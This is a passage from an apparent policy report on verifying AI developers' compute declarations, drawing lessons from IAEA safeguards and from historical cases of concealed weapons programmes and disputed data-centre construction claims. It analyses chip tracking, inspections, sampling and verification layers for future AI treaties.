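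Giving two states different amounts of inspection can be fair if the difference comes from applying the same rule to their different facilities. This is a good answer to the charge of discrimination but a weaker one to the charge of subjectivity, because someone still has to estimate, for example, how long a state would need to build a plant it doesn't have. The American and Russian experts in the NTI papers noted in 2020 that the results depended on each evaluation group's judgement. They recommended that the agency compare its plans for different states to check for consistency.

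Poor communication also made the dispute worse. Mayhew reports that at one board meeting, a senior official said the State-level concept differed from integrated safeguards and another said they were the same. The 2014 explanation was much better received, but doubts remain. PIR Center (2022), a Russian think tank, published a report on the risk that safeguards would become politicised, and Gevorgyan (2026), in *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure*, was still asking how the agency could keep the approach objective. An AI verifier that planned to watch some developers more closely than others would be wise to publish the factors behind that choice before using them.

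### Six possible units for AI

| Unit | What outsiders can observe | Who is responsible | What a judgement about it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Sales and shipments | The owner | Who uses it, and for what |
| Data centre | Building, cooling, power supply | The operator | Other sites, and runs split between sites |
| Training run | Almost nothing | The developer | Earlier runs that supplied data or methods |
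| Model | Its behaviour, once released | The developer, until someone else modifies it | Unreleased models |
| Developer | Filings, announcements, sites traced to it | The company and its managers | Chips it rents under another name |
| State | Sites on its territory, imports | The government | What its companies do abroad |

No unit is both easy to observe and under the control of whoever makes the important decisions. A data centre is the easiest to observe, but its operator may have no say in what the chips compute. The developer decides that. A training run is the unit closest to what most proposed limits are meant to control, but outsiders can see almost nothing of it.

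The IAEA could move from judging facilities to judging whole states without much difficulty because every facility is in a state whose government has promised to declare all its nuclear material. Data centres are also in states, but a developer can use chips in several countries at once. Judgements about AI could therefore move from data centres to either developers or states, and neither of these larger units contains the other.

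### Chips rented across three countries

Suppose the developer in the specimen declaration has its 10,000 H100s in its home country and rents another 40,000 in a second country. The rented chips are in a hall of 100,000 that belongs to a company from a third country. Under "other sites or rented chips", the developer still writes "nothing to declare".

A verifier who counted only the declared chips would conclude that the developer could not have reached the American threshold of 10^26 operations within a quarter. With the omitted rented chips, it could have done so in about 23 days at full theoretical speed.

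Whether the verifier notices depends on the unit it judges:

- If it checks chips, the owner's register correctly lists all 100,000 with their serial numbers and location.
- If it checks the data centre, the hall matches its declaration in size, cooling and power.
- If it checks training runs or models, it depends on what the developer reports. A released model that seemed too capable for 10,000 chips would be a clue, but the developer could keep the model to itself.
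- If it checks states, and each has to declare only the chips on its territory, all three governments can make declarations that are correct and complete.
- If it checks the developer, the "nothing to declare" is false.

Only the developer's declaration is incomplete, but the verifier can't tell this from that declaration alone. The verifier also needs the data centre's operator to list its customers and how many chips each one uses. It can then compare the 40,000 chips listed for the developer with the zero that the developer declared.

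The developer could still rent the chips through a subsidiary with an unfamiliar name, so the rules would have to treat companies under common control as one developer. The verifier would need company records that show who controls the subsidiary. In practice, it would often have to start from the building and work out which developers use it. The fifth-largest site by IT power that Epoch AI lists is a 473-megawatt data centre in Malaysia called DayOne Nusajaya, and its name doesn't identify those developers.

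It would also help if states' reporting duties extended beyond their territory. Comprehensive nuclear safeguards agreements cover material on a state's territory and material under its jurisdiction or control anywhere else. If a treaty on AI used similar wording, the host government would report the hall, the owner's government might report the chips, and the developer's government might report their use. The verifier could receive three reports of the same 40,000 chips, but that is easier to deal with than chips whose use nobody has reported, because it could use the serial numbers to avoid counting them three times.

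For some omissions, a state or a chip is a better unit of judgement than the developer. Suppose the owner never declares the hall, and neither the owner nor the developer mentions the rental. The host government might find the hall by searching its own territory, or a chip register might show 100,000 chips that had been sold but had no declared location.

A verifier could therefore keep one record for each data centre, listing its owner, operator and users. It could use these records to judge whether each developer had declared all the computing it used and whether each state had undeclared sites on its territory. Like the IAEA, the verifier could confirm what had been declared without concluding that nothing was missing.

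### Should rules apply to companies or to models?

A regulator also has to choose a trigger, the test that decides who must make a declaration. Many proposals use the amount of computing that went into training a model. The case for this, set out in Caputo (2025), is that regulators can see which companies are assembling the resources for bigger training runs, that the size of a run roughly predicts how capable the model will be, and that the burden falls on large companies that can afford it. Compute also helps verifiers because outside evidence can set an upper limit on it.

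Caputo doubts that this will keep working, because evidence is growing that developers are relying less on ever larger initial training runs. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, think the trigger should be based on the company instead. Their main example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed it, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem before it answers. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models at coding and mathematics, although the bill almost certainly wouldn't have covered it.

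A fixed threshold for training operations can miss models that get better when they have more computing time to answer each question, because it doesn't count that computing. It can also cover too much, since it will eventually apply to companies far behind the frontier as computing gets cheaper.

Training compute is also hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include failed runs, or the computing used to generate training data. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that if developers may leave out repeated work and abandoned branches, they can exclude much of the development process. Suppose a developer spends 4 × 10^25 operations on a version it abandons and 7 × 10^25 on the one it releases. The total is over the American threshold, but the released version alone is under it.

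Some dangers come from how a developer operates rather than from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal an important algorithm, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the company's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. A medicine, by contrast, hardly changes after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve each medicine separately.

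One proposal's illustrative threshold would cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing advanced general-purpose AI. The company might have to report regularly on any major new capabilities it had found, which would avoid arguments about whether an updated model counts as new.

One objection they consider is that a company could split its spending among several subsidiaries. They reply that courts and bank regulators already have tests for common control, and that with so few companies at the frontier, an attempt would be easy to spot. They take more seriously the objection that if dangerous capabilities become cheap, companies well below the spending threshold could cause great harm. They think rules for the biggest developers would still be necessary but might not be enough, and admit they have no very good answer for the smaller ones.

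A third problem for a verifier is that spending is harder to observe than buildings. Chip purchases provide a partial check. At the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 each, a company that bought 32,000 H100s in a year would have spent about $1 billion on chips alone. But it could say that it had bought most of them to serve customers, and if a company rented its chips, there would be no such purchase for the verifier to find.

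Current laws mix the two approaches. The three American state laws start with a model's training compute, then place the heaviest duties on developers with high revenue. A revenue test can miss a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell, which a spending test would include. The EU's duty to notify the Commission depends on the model's training compute. The advocacy group ARI (2026) says the US federal government has regularly been stopping the release of individual frontier models on unspecified criteria. An article in Lawfare discusses a company-based alternative that the executive branch is considering, an industry body whose rules would bind every frontier developer.

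A company-based rule is more useful than a model-based one for checking declarations, because it can require a developer to account for all the chips it uses, including rented ones. A model-based rule can leave out every chip that wasn't used to train a covered model. Compute figures would still be useful evidence, even if they no longer determined who had to declare.

### Is there anything like plutonium to count?

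A more basic objection is that nuclear safeguards work because bombs need a scarce physical material, and AI has no equivalent. If someone removes 8 kg of plutonium from a store, it is still missing when inspectors next measure the stock.

Computing time leaves no stock to measure, so a chip that spent last month on a prohibited training run looks the same as one that sat idle. The developer can move hours from one entry in the specimen declaration to another, so the shares of chip time will add up to 100% whatever the chips were doing. At full theoretical speed, the 30% marked as inference would amount to about 2.4 × 10^25 operations, enough for a hidden training run more than twice the EU threshold.

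A finished model is no easier to account for. If a thief copies its weights, the original is still there, so a stocktake would find nothing missing. The thief would also have the model without doing a training run. One copy can run on a few chips, far too few for a verifier to find from outside.

The usual reply is that chips can be counted, which makes them more like the centrifuges that enrich uranium than the uranium itself. The number of chips limits how much computing a developer can do, just as the number of centrifuges and how long they run limit how much uranium a state can enrich.

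Inspectors can weigh the uranium a centrifuge plant produces, but chips produce only data, which the developer can copy or delete. Counting chips can show whether there were enough for a prohibited training run, but not whether the run took place, who ordered it or where the finished model is now.

The limit also becomes less informative over time. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little, but developers keep finding ways to train models with less computing. If better methods halved this requirement every year, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take 1,250 in three years. A verifier would then have to keep track of much smaller groups of chips, which are harder to find.

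## How well has other evidence exposed false or incomplete declarations?

Governments have tried for decades to hide weapons programmes from verifiers, and some of those attempts show what outside evidence can and cannot detect. The AI cases are fewer and much more recent, and most involve companies that inaccurately described their own building sites.

### Iraq before 1991

Iraq declared the fuel for its research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and IAEA inspectors regularly checked it during the 1980s. The declaration was correct about the fuel but left out a large effort to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of this work took place in buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors did not visit.

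Foreign intelligence services knew about some of Iraq's purchases of nuclear equipment, but they missed its main enrichment method. Iraq was using calutrons, which use huge electromagnets to separate lighter uranium atoms from heavier ones. The United States had used calutrons in the 1940s and then abandoned them as inefficient, so few analysts expected to find any. Satellites could photograph the buildings, but nobody recognised what the buildings were for.

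The programme came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War. In April 1991, the United Nations Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its nuclear activities and give inspectors much wider access. Iraq's first declarations left out the enrichment programme. A defector then described the calutrons, and American satellite images helped inspectors work out where Iraq was moving them. In late June, inspectors photographed trucks carrying the equipment away while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. In early July, Iraq admitted to the programme, which had been running for most of a decade.

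According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. Satellite images were available before and after the war, but they became far more useful once analysts knew what to look for and inspectors could follow up on what the images showed.

### North Korea's missing plutonium

In May 1992, North Korea declared to the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium at its Yongbyon nuclear centre in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium, the waste and the dust on the equipment.

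Laboratories can work out when someone separated plutonium because one form of it, plutonium-241, slowly decays into americium-241. Separation removes the americium, which then builds up again:

Americium-241 / plutonium-241 ≈ e^(0.048*t*) − 1, where *t* is the number of years since separation

The ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 is about 5% one year after plutonium is separated, 10% after two years and 16% after three. If North Korea had separated plutonium only once, all the samples should have given the same date. Instead, they pointed to at least three operations between 1989 and 1991. The composition of the waste also did not match the declared plutonium, which suggested that there was undeclared plutonium.

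American satellite images showed two undeclared sites at Yongbyon that looked like stores for nuclear waste. Workers had tried to disguise one with earth and trees. In February 1993, the IAEA asked to inspect both sites, and its board saw the images in a closed meeting. North Korea said the sites were military and refused. In March it announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and on 1 April the board found North Korea in non-compliance, about 11 months after the declaration.

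The samples showed that the declaration was false, but not how much plutonium was missing. The waste sites and the fuel still in the reactor might have helped the agency work that out. But North Korea never allowed the inspections of the waste sites that the agency had requested, and in 1994 it unloaded the fuel in a way that destroyed much of the evidence about the reactor's past operation.

### Kumchang-ri

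In August 1998, the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence agencies had found a huge underground construction site at Kumchang-ri, in North Korea. The agencies suspected it was for a secret reactor or a plant to extract plutonium. North Korea denied that the site was nuclear.

After months of negotiation, North Korea let an American team visit the site in May 1999, nine months after the newspaper report. The team found a large network of unfinished, empty tunnels. The US State Department concluded that the site contained no reactor or plutonium plant and that its layout was unsuitable for either. A second visit a year later found nothing to change that conclusion.

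Overhead imagery showed that North Korea was digging something big, but a secret reactor was only one possible reason. The empty tunnels alone were not very strong evidence, because North Korea had plenty of time to remove equipment before the first visit. The tunnels' size and shape were better evidence because they would have been much harder to change.

A nuclear building can also look harmless in satellite images. In November 2010, North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall at Yongbyon with what it said were 2,000 centrifuges for enriching uranium. Satellites had often photographed the building, but outsiders did not know the centrifuges were there.

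### Syria's chemical weapons

In 2013, Syria joined the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks that states have given up such weapons. It declared chemical weapons at 26 locations. According to the Associated Press's *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026), the OPCW has reason to believe there were another 100 sites. If all of those prove relevant, Syria declared about a fifth of the total.

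The OPCW doubted Syria's declaration from early on, and evidence from later attacks strengthened those doubts. In 2020, its investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin, a nerve agent, on the town of Ltamenah in 2017. Syria was supposed to have given up all its sarin before that attack, so it must have kept some or made more. The investigators could establish this without knowing where the weapons were.

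President Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and its successor promised to destroy any remaining chemical weapons. In May 2026, OPCW inspectors visited "high-priority" sites that Assad's government had not declared, and reported dozens of chemical bombs and rockets at several of them. According to the news site Arab 48, Syria's mission to the OPCW counted 54 bombs like those used at Ltamenah and 25 surface-to-surface munitions like those used in a 2013 attack near Damascus. The searches also turned up ingredients for sarin and thousands of pages of documents.

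Those discoveries came more than 12 years after the declaration, and about 17 months after Assad fell. The new government had no reason to protect his version of events. According to a minister quoted in the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, by November it had handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents, arranged interviews with witnesses and opened places that inspectors had previously been unable to enter.

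The OPCW has confirmed that Syria destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). In early November, an OPCW team identified what was probably more equipment for making or using chemical weapons. Even with the government's help, the OPCW is still searching and cannot yet say that Syria's declaration is complete.

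### Iran since June 2025

Before Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA had a good account of Iran's declared enriched uranium. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) estimates that Iran had 9,040.5 kg of it as uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges enrich. This included 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60%, fairly close to weapons grade, of which the agency had verified all but 8 kg.

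After its inspectors withdrew, the IAEA kept monitoring Iran's facilities through commercial satellite images and open sources (IAEA, 2025). The images worked well for checking damage. During a second round of attacks in 2026, the agency saw damaged entrance buildings at the Natanz enrichment plant on 3 March, nine days before Iran first told it about attacks on the site. Iran also reported an attack on a heavy-water plant on 27 March, and an image taken two days later showed severe damage.

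Activity at the sites was harder to interpret. In February 2026, images showed regular activity at bombed enrichment sites, but inspectors did not know its purpose, according to Bloomberg Government's *Iran Seen Carrying Out Activity at Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026). The agency also saw the vehicles at the Isfahan tunnels mentioned earlier. In October, its Director General, Rafael Grossi, said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities, Asharq Al-Awsat reports. That is useful evidence about construction above ground, but much weaker evidence about the uranium, which Iran could move by truck.

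Images are even less useful when the verifier doesn't know where to point the satellite. In 2025, Iran told the IAEA that it had a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The agency planned to inspect it that June but cancelled the visit when the attacks began. Iran later said the plant had been attacked. A year after the cancelled visit, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was, so it could not check that claim. It even offered to begin by examining the plant's design at an office in Tehran. In its latest report, dated 13 November 2026, the agency says it is "increasingly concerned" about the plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

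Another unexplained site, Pickaxe Mountain, is easy to locate but deep underground. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, cites estimates that parts of it are 80 to 100 metres down. It also warns that satellite images can't reliably show its depth or internal design, according to Iran International.

The November report says the agency cannot conclude that Iran has not diverted its declared material, though it does not accuse Iran of doing so. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that the whereabouts of the 440.9 kg and of 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium are still unknown. Together they make up the entire 9,040.5 kg. Inspectors had visited the Bushehr nuclear power plant twice in three months, but Iran had given them no information about the state of its other facilities. According to PBS, the agency's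 guidelines call for monthly checks of highly enriched uranium, and by November it had gone 17 months without one.

The United States has offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. An informant might be able to say where the uranium went. But Iran argued that the offer could tempt the agency's inspectors to spy for Washington, and Grossi had to assure Iran that his staff would protect confidential information.

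Political pressure has not restored access either. In September 2026, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at a board meeting on 19 November. Iran argues that it does not have to accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack it.

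Some gaps in the agency's knowledge predate the attacks. Iran stopped applying the additional protocol in February 2021, which ended complementary access and updated declarations. The agency has also been unable to visit Iran's centrifuge workshops since then, so it doesn't know how many centrifuges Iran has. Even without the attacks, the agency could not have given credible assurance that Iran had no undeclared activities.

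### Have the strongest systems ever failed?

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Mauricio Baker looked at three kinds of nuclear treaty and found that the strongest widely used verification system for each had no known major failures:

- For treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, it was the IAEA's system in states with both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol.
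- For American–Russian arms limits, it was the combination of satellites and on-site inspections in three later treaties.
- For bans on nuclear tests, it was an international network of about 300 sensor stations.

Baker also found that weaker earlier systems had failed. In particular, the IAEA repeatedly missed undeclared facilities in states with only a comprehensive agreement.

The nuclear cases above don't contradict Baker's finding, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds. Iraq and North Korea had no additional protocol, and Iran stopped applying its protocol more than four years before the inspectors left. Syria's chemical weapons were outside the study's scope.

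The study counts at most a few known attempts at serious violations under these systems. If there were three and the verifiers detected them all, that record would still be compatible with a detection rate much lower than 100%. A system that detected only 37% of violations would have about a 5% chance of catching all three (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). The known attempts are also a biased sample, because they exclude any that nobody has detected.

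Another reason is that governments decide whether to accept the strongest system. A government that plans to cheat has more reason to refuse the additional protocol, or to stop applying it, as Iran did. The system with the good record will therefore not cover some of the most worrying cases.

Detecting a violation doesn't necessarily end it. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Russia denied it, and the treaty ended in 2019 with the missile still in service. Baker notes that all the weapons programmes missed by the IAEA's weaker system were discovered or abandoned before they produced a bomb. But North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, 13 years after the IAEA's board found it in non-compliance.

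Checks on AI developers today are closer to the weaker systems, because they include no right to enter a building that looks suspicious.

### Steel structures at Ajman

Khazna, a large data-centre company in the United Arab Emirates, announced in October 2024 that it was building a data centre in Ajman with 20 halls of 5 megawatts each. The company said that it had already broken ground, and the Federation of American Scientists found this accurate. A free Sentinel-2 image from the day before the announcement showed the outline of the site and disturbed ground inside it.

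On 21 April 2025, Khazna announced that the "steel structures" were complete. But an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations and bare ground across much of the eastern part of the site. The federation concludes that the claim does not appear accurate.

The image was taken 18 days before Khazna made its claim, so it doesn't quite settle the matter alone. But it is hard to believe that builders could have finished the foundations and put up the whole frame in that time, and later images add to the doubt. The foundations were still taking shape on 28 May and 10 June, and what looked like the steel frame was only nearing completion in late August, four months after the announcement.

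The federation allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", such as parts not yet visible on the site. The images therefore show that the claim was false in its ordinary sense, but not whether Khazna intended to mislead anyone. An easy next step would have been to ask the company which structures it meant and to request dated photographs of them.

Khazna also changed its timetable. In October 2024 it expected the data centre to be operational by the third quarter of 2025, but by April 2025 it gave December 2026 as the completion date for the first phase. The federation considers the later date much more realistic, since most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. An analyst could have doubted the original date without images by comparing it with how long other projects take.

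### Gas turbines at Colossus

xAI uses gas turbines to help power Colossus, its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. On 31 March 2025, a photographer flew over the site for the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal group that opposed the turbines. The pictures showed 35 turbines.

Nobody seriously disputes the count of 35 turbines, but accounts differ on how many xAI was allowed to install. The Federation of American Scientists says that xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024, and calls the 35 a clear violation. The law center said that xAI had no air permit for any of them. The county health department said that temporary turbines did not need a permit if they stayed for less than a year. Depending on which account is right, 20, 35 or none of the turbines were unauthorized. The images can't settle this, because the dispute is about permits and law.

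They also did not show how many turbines were running. Memphis's mayor said that only 15 were in use and that xAI was storing the others. The law center then published thermal images in which 33 of the 35 were giving off heat. The images contradicted the mayor's statement, although turbines are unusually easy to check this way because their exhaust is so hot.

In July 2025, about three months after the flight, the county approved 15 permanent turbines. By then xAI had begun removing some of the others. The federation counted 12 turbines in a satellite image from 19 October, a number within the limit. In January 2026, a new federal rule made clear that turbines like these need air permits even if they are temporary, which undercut the county's earlier position.

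The same site also offers a small test of estimates from imagery. The local utility had marked a planned 150-megawatt substation on a satellite picture. The federation noticed a third substation of about the same size and inferred that it could also supply about 150 megawatts. This agreed with the utility's announcement in May 2025 that xAI had asked for another 150 megawatts. But the federation's image dates from October, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a prediction made before the announcement would have been.

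Estimates of the site's total power were much less precise. Epoch AI's method, based on cooling equipment, gave a range of about 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300. That range was too wide to have exposed a modest exaggeration by the company.

### Project Matador

Fermi America is developing Project Matador, a complex of data centres and power plants in Texas. In April 2026, Fermi said on its website that it had completed the first stage of construction. Cleanview, a company that tracks data centres, checked this claim against satellite images and found that Fermi had not started putting up any of the data-centre buildings. When Cleanview compared images from different months, it saw no progress.

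The images are strong evidence that the first data centres were unfinished. But a developer might use "first stage" to mean clearing land, laying roads or preparing foundations, so whether the statement was false depends on how Fermi defined the stage. Khazna's steel structures raised the same problem of definition.

Cleanview describes the case in an announcement of new features for its customers and does not include Fermi's account. It has a commercial reason to make its discoveries sound dramatic. Still, anyone who buys images from the same dates can check whether there were buildings on the site, which makes the claim much easier to trust than an anonymous tip.

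Cleanview also says it uncovered a project before the company announced it. It reported that Amazon was planning a 7.65-gigawatt gas power plant in West Texas for a data-centre campus, and says Amazon confirmed everything Cleanview had published. Identifying the project took only a few hours, but relied on a database that had taken thousands of hours to build. Amazon would have needed to deal with regulators, landowners and suppliers for a project of that size. A developer trying to hide a much smaller site would leave fewer records.

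### What took months and what took years

| Case | What was in dispute | What settled it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | A hidden enrichment programme | Wide access after a war, a defector and imagery | Most of a decade, then about three months |
| North Korea, 1992 | How much plutonium it had separated | Samples showed the declaration was false; the true amount stayed unknown | About 11 months |
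| Kumchang-ri | The purpose of a tunnel complex | A visit | Nine months |
| Syria | Undeclared chemical weapons | A new government and inspections | More than 12 years |
| Iran | The location and state of enriched uranium | Nothing yet | 17 months so far |
| Ajman | Progress of construction | Later images, unless "steel structures" meant something unusual | About five weeks |
| Colossus | Number and use of turbines | Aerial and thermal pictures; the legal dispute took longer | Weeks |
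| Project Matador | Progress of construction | Images from several months, unless "first stage" meant site preparation | Months at most |

The times for Ajman and Project Matador refer to when suitable images existed, which could be well before anyone published a comparison.

The AI cases were quicker mainly because the evidence was outdoors and the companies had not hidden it. In the weapons cases, governments were concealing material or activities, often indoors or underground, and verifiers usually needed to get inside. Ajman is therefore not evidence that imagery could expose a hidden training cluster in five weeks.

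The AI cases also do not show how often companies make false statements, because analysts publish the mismatches they find and few people write about announcements that turned out to be true. To measure how well this kind of checking works, someone would have to choose a set of announcements in advance and compare each one with images.

All three AI disputes were about the physical site, and none tested a statement about AI training. The disputes at Ajman and Project Matador were over how far construction had got, and the one at Colossus was over how many turbines xAI had installed and was running.

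## What can outside evidence not settle, and what access would a verifier need?

An outsider could confirm every visible entry in the specimen declaration, from the cooling towers to the electricity bill, and still not know what the developer had trained. To find out, a verifier would need access, meaning permission to enter the site, read its records or install measuring equipment.

### What stays uncertain from outside

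Busy chips use a lot of power whether they are training a model or running one for customers. Scher and Thiergart think it would be hard to use power readings to distinguish the two if a government was disguising the work. Training is also becoming more like customer use, because some later stages of training consist largely of a model producing answers that software then scores.

Photographs of a building don't show who is renting the chips in it. A cloud company can switch thousands of chips from one customer to another without changing anything visible from outside.

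Small sites are also hard to identify from outside. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container that has no distinctive cooling equipment outside. A thousand of these containers would have as much computing capacity as a very large data centre. Each container would draw about 0.1 megawatts, and the paper cites an estimate that between 10,000 and 30,000 known data centres draw more than that. Millions of ordinary businesses have similar loads.

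Developers can also make progress with very little new hardware. A better training method might be a few pages of code, which would leave no trace visible from outside until someone released a product that used it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues therefore restricts some AI research as well as large training runs. It relies on interviews and whistleblowers to check those restrictions.

### How likely is anyone to notice a hidden project?

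Estimates differ partly because they assume different amounts of cooperation. Koopmanschap and Barten start from what outsiders can learn about who owns the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. They expect about a million of these (5%) to remain unaccounted for after further tracing, and treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. They think hiding even a tenth of that number in one place would be difficult but not impossible.

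The paper's estimate that about 10,000 H100-equivalents is the smallest data centre analysts can reliably find rests on a single study. In that study, a classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. The paper notes that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, and that active concealment needs much more research.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic. Its Plan A proposes a deal in which the United States and China would let each other check their AI industries. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the group estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. That estimate assumes the governments could use customer records that outside analysts don't have, from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

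The other 1.5% could still be a lot of chips. If 1.5% of today's 20.2 million chips were missing, that would be about 300,000, thirty times the number in the specimen declaration. If each were as fast as an H100, together they could pass 10^27 operations in about 39 days at full theoretical speed.

Plan A, as Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, argues that a secret project relying on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the projects that everyone could inspect. In one version of the scenario, the secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents when the world has about 200 million. That gap is reassuring if the aim is to stop anyone gaining a secret lead, but much less so if the aim is to enforce a fixed limit on training, because 500,000 H100s could pass even the loosest proposed limit in about 23 days.

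*additional research for plan a* reports that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that its analysis of such projects remains substantially uncertain.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that a combination of detection methods makes it "highly unlikely" that training spread over many small sites could stay secret. This assumes that governments have agreed to a pause and are looking for violators. MIRI campaigns for such an agreement, so an independent test of the conclusion would be valuable.

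The chance that an insider will report a violation depends heavily on how many people know about the project. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 85 of them core contributors, excluding Microsoft staff. For example, if each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.99^287, or about 94%. With 85 people, it falls to 57%. With 20 carefully chosen people who each have a 0.2% chance, it is 4%. A government would choose loyal staff and watch them closely, so the last case may be the most realistic. AI systems that take over engineering work would also reduce the number of people who need to know.

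### What each kind of access adds

Inspectors who can enter a data centre can count the chips, read their serial numbers and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart note that governments could start immediately, because this needs no new technology.

Inspectors can check a random sample instead of every chip. Suppose the developer in the specimen declaration has secretly moved 500 of its 10,000 chips elsewhere. If inspectors ask to see 60 chips chosen at random from the declared serial numbers, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. This works only if the developer can't copy serial numbers onto other chips, and it can't detect chips that were never declared.

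To cover those, a verifier would have to follow chips from the factory to their destruction. Scher and Thiergart think this is more reliable than searching for secret data centres, partly because very few companies make the chips and developers may learn to train across many small sites. If every new chip were tracked, the verifier would need to search only for chips made before the agreement.

Future chips might also help to prove where they are. A chip could answer a coded message from a server at a known location, and the delay would limit how far away it could be. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that completes the round trip within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km of the server. The chip would identify itself with a secret key, but anyone who extracted that key could have another device answer from the declared location.

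Comparing a building with its design drawings would reveal hidden rooms. The IAEA does this for nuclear plants, including during construction, and Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for data centres. An extra hall or power cable is much easier to notice before the walls are finished.

Electricity bills show average consumption, but meters on individual racks could show which chips were busy and when. The meters could also confirm that a rack was switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard shutting down a site as the last resort if a verifier can't establish what its chips are doing. Checking that chips have no power is far easier than checking that they are doing only permitted work.

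Interviews can cover things that leave no physical trace, such as who ordered a training run or whether the developer abandoned an earlier one. An inspector could ask several engineers the same questions separately and compare the answers. But staff can agree on a false story, and some will lie well. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting the questions to an agreed list so that interviews don't become a way to collect trade secrets.

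### Measuring what the chips did

A verifier with access to the computers could check a declared training run by repeating parts of it. The developer would save copies of the model at regular intervals, along with the code and data used in each interval. The verifier would choose some intervals at random, rerun the training for them on computers it trusted, and check whether the results approximately matched the saved copies.

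If the developer had divided the run into 10,000 intervals and falsified 5% of them, rerunning 60 would again give the verifier a 95% chance of choosing at least one false interval. The verifier would repeat less than 1% of the computation. But a developer might invent results that pass the comparison, and Baker and colleagues list better tests for such fakes as an unsolved research problem.

Rerunning the declared work would not reveal a second, undeclared run on the same chips. For that, the verifier would use compute accounting, which compares the total work the chips did with the work the developer declared:

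Unexplained chip time = total chip time − chip time needed for the confirmed work

The specimen declaration's 10,000 chips provided about 22 million chip-hours between October and December. With a 5% measurement error, about 1.1 million chip-hours might go unexplained, enough for 4 × 10^24 operations at full theoretical speed. The verifier could therefore rule out a hidden run above the EU's threshold of 10^25, but not one above the draft treaty's limit of 10^24. To rule that out, it would need to measure chip time to within about 1.3%. Even then, small gaps from several quarters could add up.

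### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues organise methods like these into six layers. Each layer is meant to verify compliance by itself, so that the failure of one would not ruin the whole system.

| Layer | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip keeps signed records of the work it does | Hackers or the manufacturer could defeat them; some chips might need replacing |
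| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data that chips exchange | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors on the chips | Meters track power and other signals, and trusted computers rerun samples of the work | Measurements are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff have safe ways to report violations | Violators can use a few loyal people |
| Interviews | Verifiers question staff and look for contradictions | Staff can lie |
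| National intelligence | Governments use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The last three are available now, although nobody knows how reliable they would be. The first three could provide much more detail about what the chips did, but they need years of work.

The report expresses particular doubt about relying on features inside existing chips. In 2020, for example, a graduate student with a laptop broke the security of a certified Intel component. If millions of AI chips had a flaw that software couldn't fix, someone would have to replace them, and four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

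External devices should be cheaper. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the initial verification hardware for Plan A would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. Those figures assume that the devices work, which researchers have yet to establish.

### How ready is the technology?

Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that governments could probably verify many agreements very soon, if they were willing to admit inspectors. Most of the technical methods in their report needed years of research, but they argued that physical access could often replace these methods.

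In *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that rules about what data centres compute were not yet verifiable, but would be after five years of serious effort. Their plan involves putting specialised verification hardware in data centres and building a separate data centre that both sides have checked and can trust.

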